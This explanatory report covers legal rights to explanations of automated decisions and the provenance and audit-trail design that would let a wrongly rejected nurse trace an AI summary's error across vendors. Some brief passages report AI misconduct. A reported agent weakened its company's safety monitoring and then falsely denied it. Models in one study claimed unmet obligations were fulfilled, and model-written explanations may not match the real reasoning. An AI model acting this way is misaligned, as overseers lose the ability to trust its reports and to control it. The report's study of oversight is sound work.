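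| What the person learns | The procedure and principles applied, and which personal data the controller used | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| Who must answer | The controller, which can be an upstream scoring company | The deployer | The creditor |
| Whether the nurse could use it | Yes | Yes, once the rules on high-risk systems apply | No |

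The word "solely" excludes many people from the GDPR's right. If a recruiter studies the nurse's application, considers Vendor B's score and makes a real choice, Article 22 might not apply. Article 86 still could, because it requires only that the employer base the decision on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is mainly useful in cases like this.

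Article 86 may not apply directly to Vendor A's tool. The AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for someone else's assessment, unless it profiles people. A summariser might be exempt, much as it might be under Colorado's exclusion for summarising tools. The employer would still have to explain the main elements of the decision, including the licence.

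The start date is a further difficulty. Under the original AI Act, both Article 86 and the rules on recruitment systems were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would delay the rules on these systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged but postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that during the delay there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to. Applicants should check the dates in the amended Act before relying on Article 86.

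The omnibus also proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which companies may automate decisions. A company could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for employers to justify automatic rejections, but applicants would still have the right to contest them.

Borrowers have had the clearest right to an explanation since 20 November 2026, when the Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. According to SmarterArticles, Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, notes that automated processing need only be "involved" in the credit check for the right to apply. Borrowers can also request human intervention, give their own view, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by November 2025, but a German parliamentary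 committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

In the EU, the borrower whose four years of employment became "four months" in an AI tool's note could ask the lender for an explanation and a review, and for a copy of the note under the GDPR. The lender is convenient to ask, but it may have to get details of the tool from its supplier. The CJEU saw the same problem with relying on banks to explain SCHUFA's scores.

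### Fines and the United Kingdom

Regulators can also punish breaches of Article 22. Rijo links the article to an €825 million fine on Uber, and gives the example of fraud software that deactivates a driver's account. A fine of that size gives companies a strong reason to review their systems, but drivers do not receive the money, and a fine does not in itself reopen anyone's case.

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that companies that provide safeguards may now make significant decisions automatically, except where the decision involves sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

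A British employer would therefore not have to justify its use of automation to the nurse but would have to offer a way to challenge the result. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Whether an upstream score can itself be a decision is less certain, because British courts may take recent CJEU rulings into account but are not bound by them. The nurse would still have the right to a copy of their data.

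In a January 2026 report covering AI agents, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, stressed that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use. It listed dividing responsibility between controllers and processors along the supply chain as one of the difficulties. The nurse's request could stall if the employer and its vendors each regarded another company as the controller.

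### Whether the explanations are any use

Critics accept that the right exists but doubt its value. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", according to SmarterArticles. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed research meant to connect the law with explainable AI and found that most of it failed to. SmarterArticles concludes that companies may send explanations that are correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the people who receive them.

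The best reply to the critics comes from the CJEU, which stated in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that an explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". In the judgment, the court said the main purpose of the right is to help people contest decisions. An explanation that gives someone nothing to challenge should therefore fail the legal test, even if it is accurate. On this view, the critics have found that companies break the rule or that researchers misunderstand it, not that the rule itself is flawed.

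That is convincing as a reading of the law, but people who receive a useless explanation still have to recognise that it is useless and then enforce their rights. CK had a final court ruling in her favour, and the good score she saw plainly contradicted the refusal she got. The nurse would have neither advantage. An employer could write that the model "considered qualifications, experience and licence history", and the nurse might reasonably take this for a complete answer.

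People also can do little to check whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court had worried that companies could give false ones, and its expert's list would have let CK test the answers herself. The CJEU did not adopt that list. It relied instead on access to personal data to reveal wrong facts, and on authorities and courts to examine protected material. This works for the nurse, who knows the licence is valid, but it would work less well for an applicant who was told that the model gave little weight to a career break and could not check.

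A short letter also could not cover all the criteria behind a complex score. SCHUFA used more than 250 for its scores for six industries, according to lecture slides by Blasek (2025). It has since introduced a score with twelve criteria, though Hubrig doubts that these are as transparent as the company suggests. A simpler score is at least easier to explain, but language models like those in the nurse's chain do not work from a fixed list of criteria, and the techniques for finding out what influenced them have technical limits.

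Employers that receive many requests may well have an AI tool write the explanations. That tool could make the same kinds of mistakes as Vendor A's. To guard against this, the employer could attach the exact text that the scoring model read. In the nurse's case, that text is a few sentences long and includes the words "lapsed in 2021".

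## Recording where each piece of content came from

An employer can attach the exact text that its scoring model read only if someone saved that text. Even then, a reader needs a provenance record to tell whether the nurse, the summarising tool or someone else introduced the words "lapsed in 2021".

### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has published a general vocabulary for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of a piece of content with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or software.

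Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" an entity, and an entity "was generated by" an activity. An entity "was derived from" an earlier one if the earlier one influenced it. Other relations record which agent took part in an activity and on whose behalf that agent acted.

In PROV terms, the nurse's case looks like this:

1. The interview generated the recording.
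2. The summarising activity used the recording and generated the summary. Vendor A's tool carried it out on behalf of the employer.
3. The scoring activity used the summary and generated the score of 58. Vendor B's model carried it out on behalf of the employer.
4. The rejecting activity used the score and the cut-off of 70, and generated the rejection. The employer's own agent carried it out.

The rejection was derived from the score, the score from the summary, and the summary from the recording. Anyone can follow these links from the rejection back to what the nurse said. The graph also shows that the scoring activity never used the recording, so Vendor B's model could not have detected the mistake. But the graph would look the same if the summary had said "renewed", so reviewers can use it to find the relevant records but must compare them themselves.

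PROV treats a changed thing as a new entity. If Vendor A's tool writes a second summary, the new text needs its own identifier. Otherwise Vendor B's log could point to a text its model never received. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows formally that a system can log every revision accurately and still apply an undeclared rule about which records count as the same thing.

### What PROV-AGENT adds

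PROV is older than today's language models and has no terms for a prompt or a call to a model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include them. An AI agent is a type of PROV agent, and each use of a tool is an activity. Each call to a model is a separate activity, linked to the prompt, the response, and details such as the model's name, provider and temperature, which controls how much its output varies.

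Developers add a short marker to each tool's code and route calls to the model through a wrapper. The software then creates these records automatically by saving the inputs and outputs as the system runs.

Souza and colleagues designed their demonstration around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the results of different settings, and a language model chooses the settings for the next layer. Each choice influences the next, so one error could spread through the whole part. With the provenance graph, an engineer can retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and trace a faulty choice back to its origin and forward to everything it affected.

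Tracing backward leads the nurse from the rejection to the recording, and tracing forward would show whether the employer had used the same summary for a second vacancy.

The demonstration is limited evidence for the design. Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the printer system, which was still under development, and did not measure how accurately or quickly anyone found errors. Someone also has to spot a faulty decision before the search for its cause can start. A single laboratory controlled the whole system, whereas the nurse's employer would need two vendors to keep compatible records, a problem discussed in the next section.

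### What to store at each step

A record made for debugging may leave out information that someone needs to challenge a decision later. For each step, the organisation running the system should store at least the following.

| What to store | Why a challenge may need it |
|---|---|
| Input | To compare the output with the exact material the system received |
| Output | To see the text as the system wrote it, before anyone edited it |
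| Model and version | To identify the model, because an updated one might not make the same mistake |
| Instructions | To check whether the prompt caused the problem, for example by asking only for weaknesses |
| Settings | To account for length limits and random variation |
| Retrieved documents | To see what else the system looked up, in the version it saw |
| Time | To establish the order of events and which versions were in use |
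| Responsible party | To know who ran the step, for whom, and whether a person checked it |

An invented record for Vendor A's summary might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Summarise the interview for application 4471 |
| Input | Recording R-4471, 24 minutes |
| Output | Summary S-4471, first version, full text attached |
| Model and version | Vendor A Summariser 3.2, with the name and version of its base model |
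| Instructions | Prompt 17: describe qualifications and experience in 150 words |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2 |
| Retrieved documents | None |
| Time | 3 March 2027, 10:42 |
| Responsible party | Vendor A, on behalf of the employer; no human review |
| Fourth claim in the summary | "Nursing licence lapsed in 2021" |
| Source of the fourth claim | Recording R-4471, from 11:08 to 11:14 |

Only the last row makes the error easy to find. A reviewer who plays those six seconds hears the nurse say "renewed in 2021". Without the link, the reviewer would have to listen to 24 minutes of audio, and would probably do that only if they already suspected the summary was wrong.

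The link should lead to the audio, not only to a transcript. If transcription software had misheard the nurse, the transcript would also contain "lapsed" and would seem to confirm the summary. The model that writes the summary may attach a claim to the wrong passage, so somebody still has to check that the passage supports the claim. Links cannot reveal omissions either, because a missing fact has no claim to link from.

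### Tests of provenance systems

Researchers proposed several fuller systems in 2026. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a record that links individual arguments to their sources. Its example is labelling data from heating and ventilation equipment, where one wrong label can cause errors in every program that uses the data. The design has seven requirements, including that every proposal must cite its evidence and that a reviewer must be able to challenge it before it takes effect. The record must also attribute every decision and never overwrite its history.

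The synthetic building has 247 data points, 18 of them ambiguous. The working software runs the full process on one of these, a temperature sensor with "DISCH" in its name. One AI agent is given only the name and produces an argument that the sensor measures discharge air. Another uses the manual, which places the sensor where air mixes. The two labels start with nearly equal scores, 0.045 for discharge air and 0.044 for mixed air.

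A reviewer then rejects an argument against the label "mixed air" because the argument relies on the abbreviation alone. This raises the label's score to 0.821. After the reviewer adds an argument that cites the manual, the score rises to 1.758 and the system chooses mixed air. The record keeps the rejected argument and the reason for rejecting it. A similar record for the nurse would show whether a recruiter had checked the licence claim or only approved the whole summary.

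However, these scores are not probabilities that a label is correct, and Akhtar and Freeman selected some of the starting values for illustration. The software also overwrites an argument if someone edits it twice, so it does not yet keep the promised permanent history. Akhtar and Freeman have not measured whether the process improves decisions or how much work it creates. Akhtar works for MongoDB, whose database the software uses. The design also gives an expert employee the power to challenge, so an affected person would need a separate way to do so.

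Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, observes that a system can reach the right decision on the wrong grounds. In one experiment, a model searched a small set of company documents and chose an action. It chose correctly in all 15 runs, but in 6 of them it cited documents that did not govern the case, such as a research note. All six came from the two scenarios where no document applied. When a separate step first decided which documents applied, one version of the system made no such errors and another made two. These versions needed 20% and 37% more calls to the model.

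Salas also tested what happens when a rule changes after the work is complete. A new privacy rule affected one of six tasks. Over three runs, a system without a record of dependencies repeated all six tasks each time, for a total of 18, while a system that tracked dependencies repeated only the affected task, for a total of 3. Both ended with up-to-date results.

The same method would help after someone corrects the nurse's summary. The employer could identify the score and the rejection as results that depended on the summary, and leave a separate reference check alone. This depends on complete records, since a system can't flag a result if nobody recorded what it depended on.

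These tests are small, and Salas wrote the scenarios. The system did much worse on less familiar material. A rule meant to stop decisions based on incomplete documents caught all 23 incomplete sets in a new collection, but it also blocked all 7 complete ones, which shows that software can reliably enforce a bad rule.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, have a more ambitious aim. They want records that make it possible to calculate how much each party contributed to a harm. Their measure subtracts one probability from another:

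contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had this party's decisions been removed or neutralised)

In the nurse's case, the error in the summary made the rejection certain, and an accurate summary would have prevented it, so Vendor A's contribution is close to 1. Hu and colleagues would also consider whether a party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They acknowledge that investigators cannot observe the contribution directly and would have to estimate it from logs and experiments such as replay.

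In their own experiments, Hu and colleagues addressed the narrower question of whether monitors can predict which tasks will fail by reading partial logs of AI agents at work. They trained monitors using four sets of test tasks and report that every one clearly outperformed chance. On web-browsing tasks, the estimated risk of failure was 0.510 for a badly aimed search, typically a quarter of the way through, and 0.038 for a search that suited the task.

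This helps stop an agent before it does damage, but it doesn't establish who is responsible. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad search to the developer of one of the agent's tools, who they say failed to set limits on searching. The log shows that the search was bad but doesn't show that this developer caused it. A monitor trained on failed tasks might also detect nothing unusual in the nurse's chain, where every system completed its task.

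### AI-drafted police reports

Police reports are a real example of lost provenance. Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, uses a language model to write a report from an officer's body-camera audio. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill in gaps and sign a statement that they have reviewed it. Prosecutors and courts may later rely on the report.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated the product in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save its first draft. An officer could copy the text into another system, but the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a panel that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

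If a report stated that someone had made a threatening gesture, nobody could later check whether the officer or the software had written that. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, which the software might turn into an agreement or even a confession. Some mistakes are easier to catch, such as one Techdirt mentions from a Utah report, in which the AI wrote that an officer had turned into a frog.

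Axon kept an audit log, but for Draft One the log recorded little more than an officer's request for a draft, their signature on the disclosure and any changes to settings. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list the reports written with the product. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports because it required each one to include a sentence about Draft One and could search for those words.

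An Axon director argued that officers who use a word processor do not have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processor draft comes from one author, whereas Axon's Draft One software generates text and passes it to an officer. EFF has the better argument when the wording is disputed, because an officer can be asked about their own earlier wording but may not remember which words came from the software.

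California addressed the problem in Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, said in a California Senate press release that she supported it because police narratives often "become the default truth" even when they contain errors.

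The law is now section 13663 of California's *Penal Code*. A report written with AI must name each program used and carry a standard disclosure, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. For as long as the police agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first AI draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which audio or video footage went into the report.

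A defence lawyer who obtains these records can compare the draft with the final report to see what the officer changed, and compare both with the footage. This is close to what the nurse needs. But the audit trail does not have to include the model's version, its instructions or the officer's successive edits. If an officer generates several drafts, the agency only has to keep the first.

An early version of the law, on the California Legislature's record, would have required agencies to keep every draft. Later amendments narrowed the audit trail, according to a California Legislature analysis from September 2025. The final law also does not mention transcripts, although Axon's *Draft One User Guide* explains that software transcribes the audio before Draft One writes the narrative. A lawyer could therefore prove that the draft misreported the footage without being able to tell whether the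 transcription or the drafting caused the error.

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Axon would have to change its product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon appears to have changed the product so that it can keep first drafts. The contents page of an edition of the guide that Axon labels "legacy" lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". Agencies in California may not all use the feature, and there seems to be no published audit or court ruling yet on whether they comply.

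Other authorities were undecided about the technology or refused it. San Diego's police department asked vendors for information about such tools in July 2026 and was still considering them in October (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance, according to EFF's review of 2025.

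### How provenance records fail

A log can list everything a model received without showing what influenced its output. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting was not derived from it. If Vendor B's model had received both the summary and a copy of the valid licence, the log would show both inputs, but not that the output was based on the summary rather than the licence. An investigator could test which input affected the output by replaying the step with one of them changed.

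A language model produces an explanation of its decision in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can sound plausible without describing the calculation that led to the result. One of Souza and colleagues' example queries retrieves a model's response to find the reasoning behind its decision, but that response is evidence only of what the model wrote. Vendor B's model could write that experience had counted most even if the licence had taken 23 points off the nurse's score.

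Salas found that models' claims about their own work can also be unreliable. In all three runs of one test, a system closed a case based on the model's claim that it had met every obligation, although the required evidence for one was missing. Asking the model to review its plan beforehand did not prevent this. A provenance record should therefore label a model's explanation as the model's own statement and store it separately from evidence that someone can check.

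Copying text by hand breaks the link to its source. If a recruiter types "licence lapsed" into a form, the form's log will probably list the recruiter as the source. PROV can represent the copying as an activity, but only if someone records it. A form could have a field for the source of each entry, or import the text with its identifier. A plain disclosure sentence also helps because it can survive copying, as the Palm Beach reports showed.

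Content credentials are meant to carry provenance with a file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that includes technology and media companies. Software that creates or edits a file attaches a digitally signed statement of what it did. The signature helps others detect later changes but doesn't certify that the content is true. For example, Vendor A could attach a valid credential to the summary that says "lapsed".

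The credential can also get lost. Some websites remove such data when they process an image, and a screenshot does not include it. Text is especially vulnerable, since someone who copies a sentence from a labelled document usually doesn't copy the label. A missing credential is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. An organisation can reduce the damage by also keeping the provenance record in its own system.

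Good records conflict with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should use only the personal data they need. The GDPR also requires them to keep the data no longer than necessary. A recorded interview may reveal an applicant's health, family circumstances or problems with a former employer, and a complete log could copy all of this at every step. The employer can limit the risk by storing the recording once, restricting access to it and referring to it in other records only by its identifier.

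Axon's documents show two ways to reduce what a company keeps. For a feature that learns an agency's writing style, Axon deletes its working copies of drafts and reports within six hours but leaves the originals where they were stored. In a separate analysis of how officers edit drafts, Axon (2025) removes identifying details and keeps the findings indefinitely. Anonymous findings could show that a summariser often confuses "renewed" with "lapsed", but they would not help the nurse prove what happened in one interview.

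For that, the employer has to keep the original recording for as long as the nurse can still challenge the decision. The GDPR allows organisations to refuse to erase data they need for legal claims, but this exception does not specify exactly how long an employer should keep a rejected applicant's interview. If the employer deletes the recording too early, the provenance record will still identify the six seconds that would have proved the mistake, but nobody will be able to play them.

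## Keeping an audit trail across several vendors

Even when every company in a chain keeps good records, nobody may be able to combine them. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events that lets someone else check what happened. In a chain of AI systems, each company keeps only its own part of the trail, with its own labels and deletion dates. In the nurse's case, the three logs might look like this.

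| Company | What its log contains | Its label for the case | How long it keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | The recording and the summary | Recording R-4471 | 30 days |
| Vendor B | The summary and the score | Scoring job 90216 | One year |
| Employer | The score, the cut-off and the rejection | Application 4471 | Two years |

To find the mistake, someone has to discover that the three labels refer to the same applicant before Vendor A deletes the recording. The vendors have reasons not to help, since their logs may contain trade secrets, other applicants' data or evidence of their own mistakes. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a person supervising an AI agent may see only its final output, while another company controls the logs of the earlier steps.

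*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that passes work from one agent to the next, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. In the nurse's chain, that is the employer. This makes sense because only the employer has a contract with both vendors. The paper also asks developers to let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf, but that would not help the nurse, because the agent acted for the employer.

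### A shared trace identifier

The employer can start by creating one identifier for each application and sending it with every request. Under W3C's Trace Context standard, the sender adds a line to each web request with a 32-character trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole job, and a 16-character identifier for the current step. Each system logs both, then replaces the step identifier with its own before calling the next system. Someone searching the three logs for the nurse's trace identifier would find the summary, the score and the rejection, and could use the step identifiers to put them in order.

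OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such records, defines standard names for the details of a call to a generative AI model, such as the model's name and the amount of text it processed. A reviewer can use these names to search different vendors' logs in the same way. Recording the text of prompts and responses, which may be sensitive, is optional. The nurse's case depends on that text, so the employer would have to ask both vendors to record it.

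Engineers built these tools to find faults and delays, and some common ways of using them are unsuitable for evidence. To save money, companies often store only a sample of traces. If Vendor A stored one in 100, the nurse's trace would probably be missing. A company may also replace an incoming identifier with a new one at the edge of its network for security reasons, which breaks the trail unless it records both identifiers together. And if a summary sits in a database for a week before Vendor B's model scores it, the employer has to store the identifier with the summary, because the web request that carried the identifier will have ended.

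The companies must also agree on when two records refer to the same thing. Case gives the example of a version number that goes up with every edit. If Vendor A's tool gave the summary a new number after fixing a comma, a search for the old number could miss the text that Vendor B's model scored.

### Whether agent protocols carry provenance

AI agents increasingly communicate through standard protocols. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) names two: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to each other.

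The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can carry provenance but do not guarantee it. A2A gives each task an identifier, and MCP matches each response to its request. Both also let developers attach extra information, such as a trace identifier or a link to a source. But the versions published in 2025 did not require a message to identify the sources of its content, so a summary of a recording could arrive with a valid task identifier and no link to the recording.

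*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every A2A server keep an audit log, and provides a sample record. The record has fields for the overall workflow, the current step, the step that called it, both agents' identities, their permissions, the time and the outcome. A reviewer could use it to see which agent gave work to which. But it has no field for the text that passed between them, and the only outcomes are "completed", "failed" and "rejected", so Vendor A's faulty summary would be logged as "completed".

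### Signed receipts

Two companies' logs may disagree about what one sent to the other. The companies can prevent this by exchanging a signed receipt at each hand-over. A digital signature is a code that the sender uses a secret key to calculate from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message.

When Vendor A delivered the nurse's summary, its software would sign a receipt with the trace identifier, the time, the recipient and a fingerprint of the text. The employer's software would check the fingerprint against the text it received and sign the receipt too. The employer and Vendor B would do the same at the next hand-over. If Vendor A later said that it had delivered a different summary, the receipt would show whether that was true. If the fingerprints on the two receipts differed, the text must have changed while the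 employer had it.

A signature identifies only a key, so the employer also needs a register of which agent uses each key, which company is responsible for that agent and when the key was valid. If every agent at a vendor shared one key, the receipt would identify the company but not the system that wrote the text.

### Hash chains

The fingerprint on a receipt is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text of any length. With SHA-256, a widely used method, changing a single letter produces a very different code, and nobody has found a practical way to create two texts with the same code.

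A hash chain uses these codes to protect a whole log. The hash of each entry covers the new record and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ means that the software joins the two before hashing them. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) build their log this way in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, using "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash for the first entry. Vendor A's log might contain the following entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

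| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received recording R-4471 | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | Wrote summary with "licence lapsed in 2021" | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Delivered summary to employer | 7c09 | e2b8 |

If someone at Vendor A later changes "lapsed" to "renewed" in entry 2, the hash of that entry will no longer be 7c09, but entry 3 will still contain 7c09. A reviewer who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

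However, Vendor A could recalculate every hash after the change and present a new log with no mismatches. It could also delete the last few entries, because a shorter chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but for an unsigned chain this is true only if someone outside the company has a copy of the latest hash. Signatures do not fully solve the problem, because a company that signs its own log can also sign a rewritten version.

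Vendor A should therefore send its latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes publishing such hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In the nurse's case, a daily message to the employer might be enough. An independent timestamping service would be safer, because the employer and Vendor A might both want to hide the mistake.

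Even with an outside copy, a hash chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since that copy was made. Like a content credential, it does not prove that the entries were true, nor does it prove that the log is complete, because Vendor A's software might never have recorded some events. Receipts help reveal missing entries, such as when the employer has a signed receipt for a summary that does not appear in Vendor A's log.

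Hashes also let a company commit to a record without revealing it. Vendor A could publish the summary's hash on the day its tool wrote the summary and keep the text private. If a dispute arose, Vendor A would show the text to a reviewer, who would calculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

Short or predictable records need an extra step. Someone who suspected that a record read either "licence renewed" or "licence lapsed" could hash both phrases and see which one matched. Vendor A can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before it calculates the hash:

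published code = SHA-256(record ‖ random number)

Vendor A keeps the number secret and reveals it with the record. Nobody can recover the text from the code, so if Vendor A deletes the only copy of the summary, the code can't prove what it said.

### Two designs from 2026

Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail that covers a language model from its training data to its everyday use. It records technical events as well as human decisions, including who approved a system, for what purpose, and who allowed an exception to the usual controls. In one imagined case, a hospital uses an assistant to draft notes of patients' visits. After a series of delayed follow-ups, investigators could use the trail to find out which version and instructions were in use, and whether the hospital required clinicians to review the drafts.

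This would be valuable in the nurse's case too. The trail could show who at the employer decided that Vendor B's model should read only the summary, and whether they considered giving it the transcript.

Under this design, each company can publish a signed pointer and a few harmless details, such as a model version or a hash, instead of sharing its full logs. The pointer gives the location of a log and the number of an entry. Vendor B could use Vendor A's pointer to confirm that an entry for the summary existed, without seeing the interview. But the nurse needs the actual text, so someone must eventually open the entry.

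Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small software library to show that the design is practical. They call its overhead modest but report no measurements. They acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) criticise that design for concentrating on how companies train and deploy a model. They want more detail about what an agent does in operation, such as failed attempts, approvals and work it passes to others. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. A log that contained only the final email would omit these earlier steps.

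They also point out that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. Suppose the employer requires a recruiter to compare each summary with the recording before a rejection. If the log has no field for the reviewer, nobody can tell whether the employer followed its rule, however many other events are logged. An empty field is little better, since it could mean that no review took place or that nobody recorded one. The software should therefore record "no human review" explicitly.

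Aegis, a tool developed by Nian and colleagues, checks each action before an agent carries it out, then adds a signed entry to a hash chain. Over 1,000 actions, the typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so even a delay of 23.1 milliseconds would add only about 2% to a one-second response. Speed is therefore a poor excuse for not keeping a protected log. However, the developers measured the delay themselves, and they did not include the cost of long-term storage or the effort of getting several companies to cooperate.

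Getting companies to cooperate is the harder problem in auditing a chain. Aegis reliably records which agent carried out an action but only part of the sequence of requests that led to it. The employer's log might show that its agent sent the rejection but not that Vendor A's tool wrote the summary used to make it. Nian and colleagues list joint audits, in which each company holds part of the evidence, as an unsolved problem, and they have not tested a complete audit of any working system.

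They also tested what investigators can recover when logs are missing. If models add hidden statistical signals to their text as they write, software can later estimate which agent wrote each part. In groups of four to six agents, the software attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but its score fell to between 21% and 24% in a harsher test that removed every agent's identity. This method might show that Vendor A's tool wrote the word "lapsed", but only if Vendor A had installed the signals in advance, and it could not show what the nurse had said.

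An agent should not be able to edit the log of its own actions or decide what goes into it. Aegis meets this condition because it sits between the agent and its tools and writes the record itself. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. Investigators would have had little reason to trust a log which that agent controlled.

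### The AI Act's duties on logs

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, high-risk systems such as Vendor B's model must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so it does not expressly require Vendor B's log to contain the summary that its model scored.

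The Act calls a company that develops a system or markets it under its own name a "provider". Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. In the nurse's case, Vendor B and the employer would each have to keep the logs they control.

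None of these duties applies yet. The digital omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, cites delays in technical standards as one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by then. Companies therefore still have no official EU standard for logging under the Act.

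Vendor A's tool wrote the nurse's summary on 3 March 2027, nine months before the duties begin. Even a later applicant might not benefit, because if Vendor B puts its model on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the new rules will not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. Vendors update AI products often, so this exemption may not last long, but people could disagree about which updates are significant. Replacing the base model seems likely to count.

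### Whether an upstream summariser falls outside the Act

Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and Vendor A's tool may be exempt as a preparatory tool. If so, the Act does not directly require Vendor A to keep any log, even though its tool made the mistake.

Article 25 may apply to Vendor A indirectly. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose tools, services or components are "used or integrated in" that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, this covers companies that supply inputs to high-risk systems. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

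If Vendor B built Vendor A's summariser into its own hiring product, the two companies would need such an agreement. But in the nurse's chain, the employer bought the products separately. The employer could argue that Vendor B's model "used" Vendor A's summaries, but Vendor B would struggle to make an agreement with a company it doesn't know about.

The employer could also be responsible under another part of the article, which makes a company a provider if it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that bought a note-taking aid and used its notes as input to a hiring score may have done this. It would then take on a provider's duties, including those on logs. Under the amended text in RGPD's *Article 25*, Vendor A would have to give the employer technical documents, information about known faults, and access for testing.

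Vendor A can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its tool into a high-risk system. A sentence in its terms of use might be enough. The duty also concerns the tool in general, so Vendor A could comply fully and still delete the nurse's interview. The EU has postponed the part of the Act that includes Article 25, as the European Commission's *Article 25* page confirms. For now, the employer has to protect the record through its contract with Vendor A.

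### A record deleted too early

Suppose that Vendor A stores the interview recordings, the employer keeps no copies, and events unfold as follows.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 March 2027 | Vendor A's tool writes the summary |
| 30 | 2 April 2027 | The rejection notice arrives, and Vendor A deletes the recording and the summary |
| 45 | 17 April 2027 | The nurse asks the employer for the records |

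The nurse asked for the recording only 15 days after learning of the decision, but Vendor A had deleted it 15 days before the request, following its normal schedule. An employer in Colorado would have met its 30-day deadline for the notice. Vendor B still has the words "lapsed in 2021", and the nurse can show a valid licence. But without the recording, nobody can prove whether the nurse misspoke or Vendor A's tool misreported the interview.

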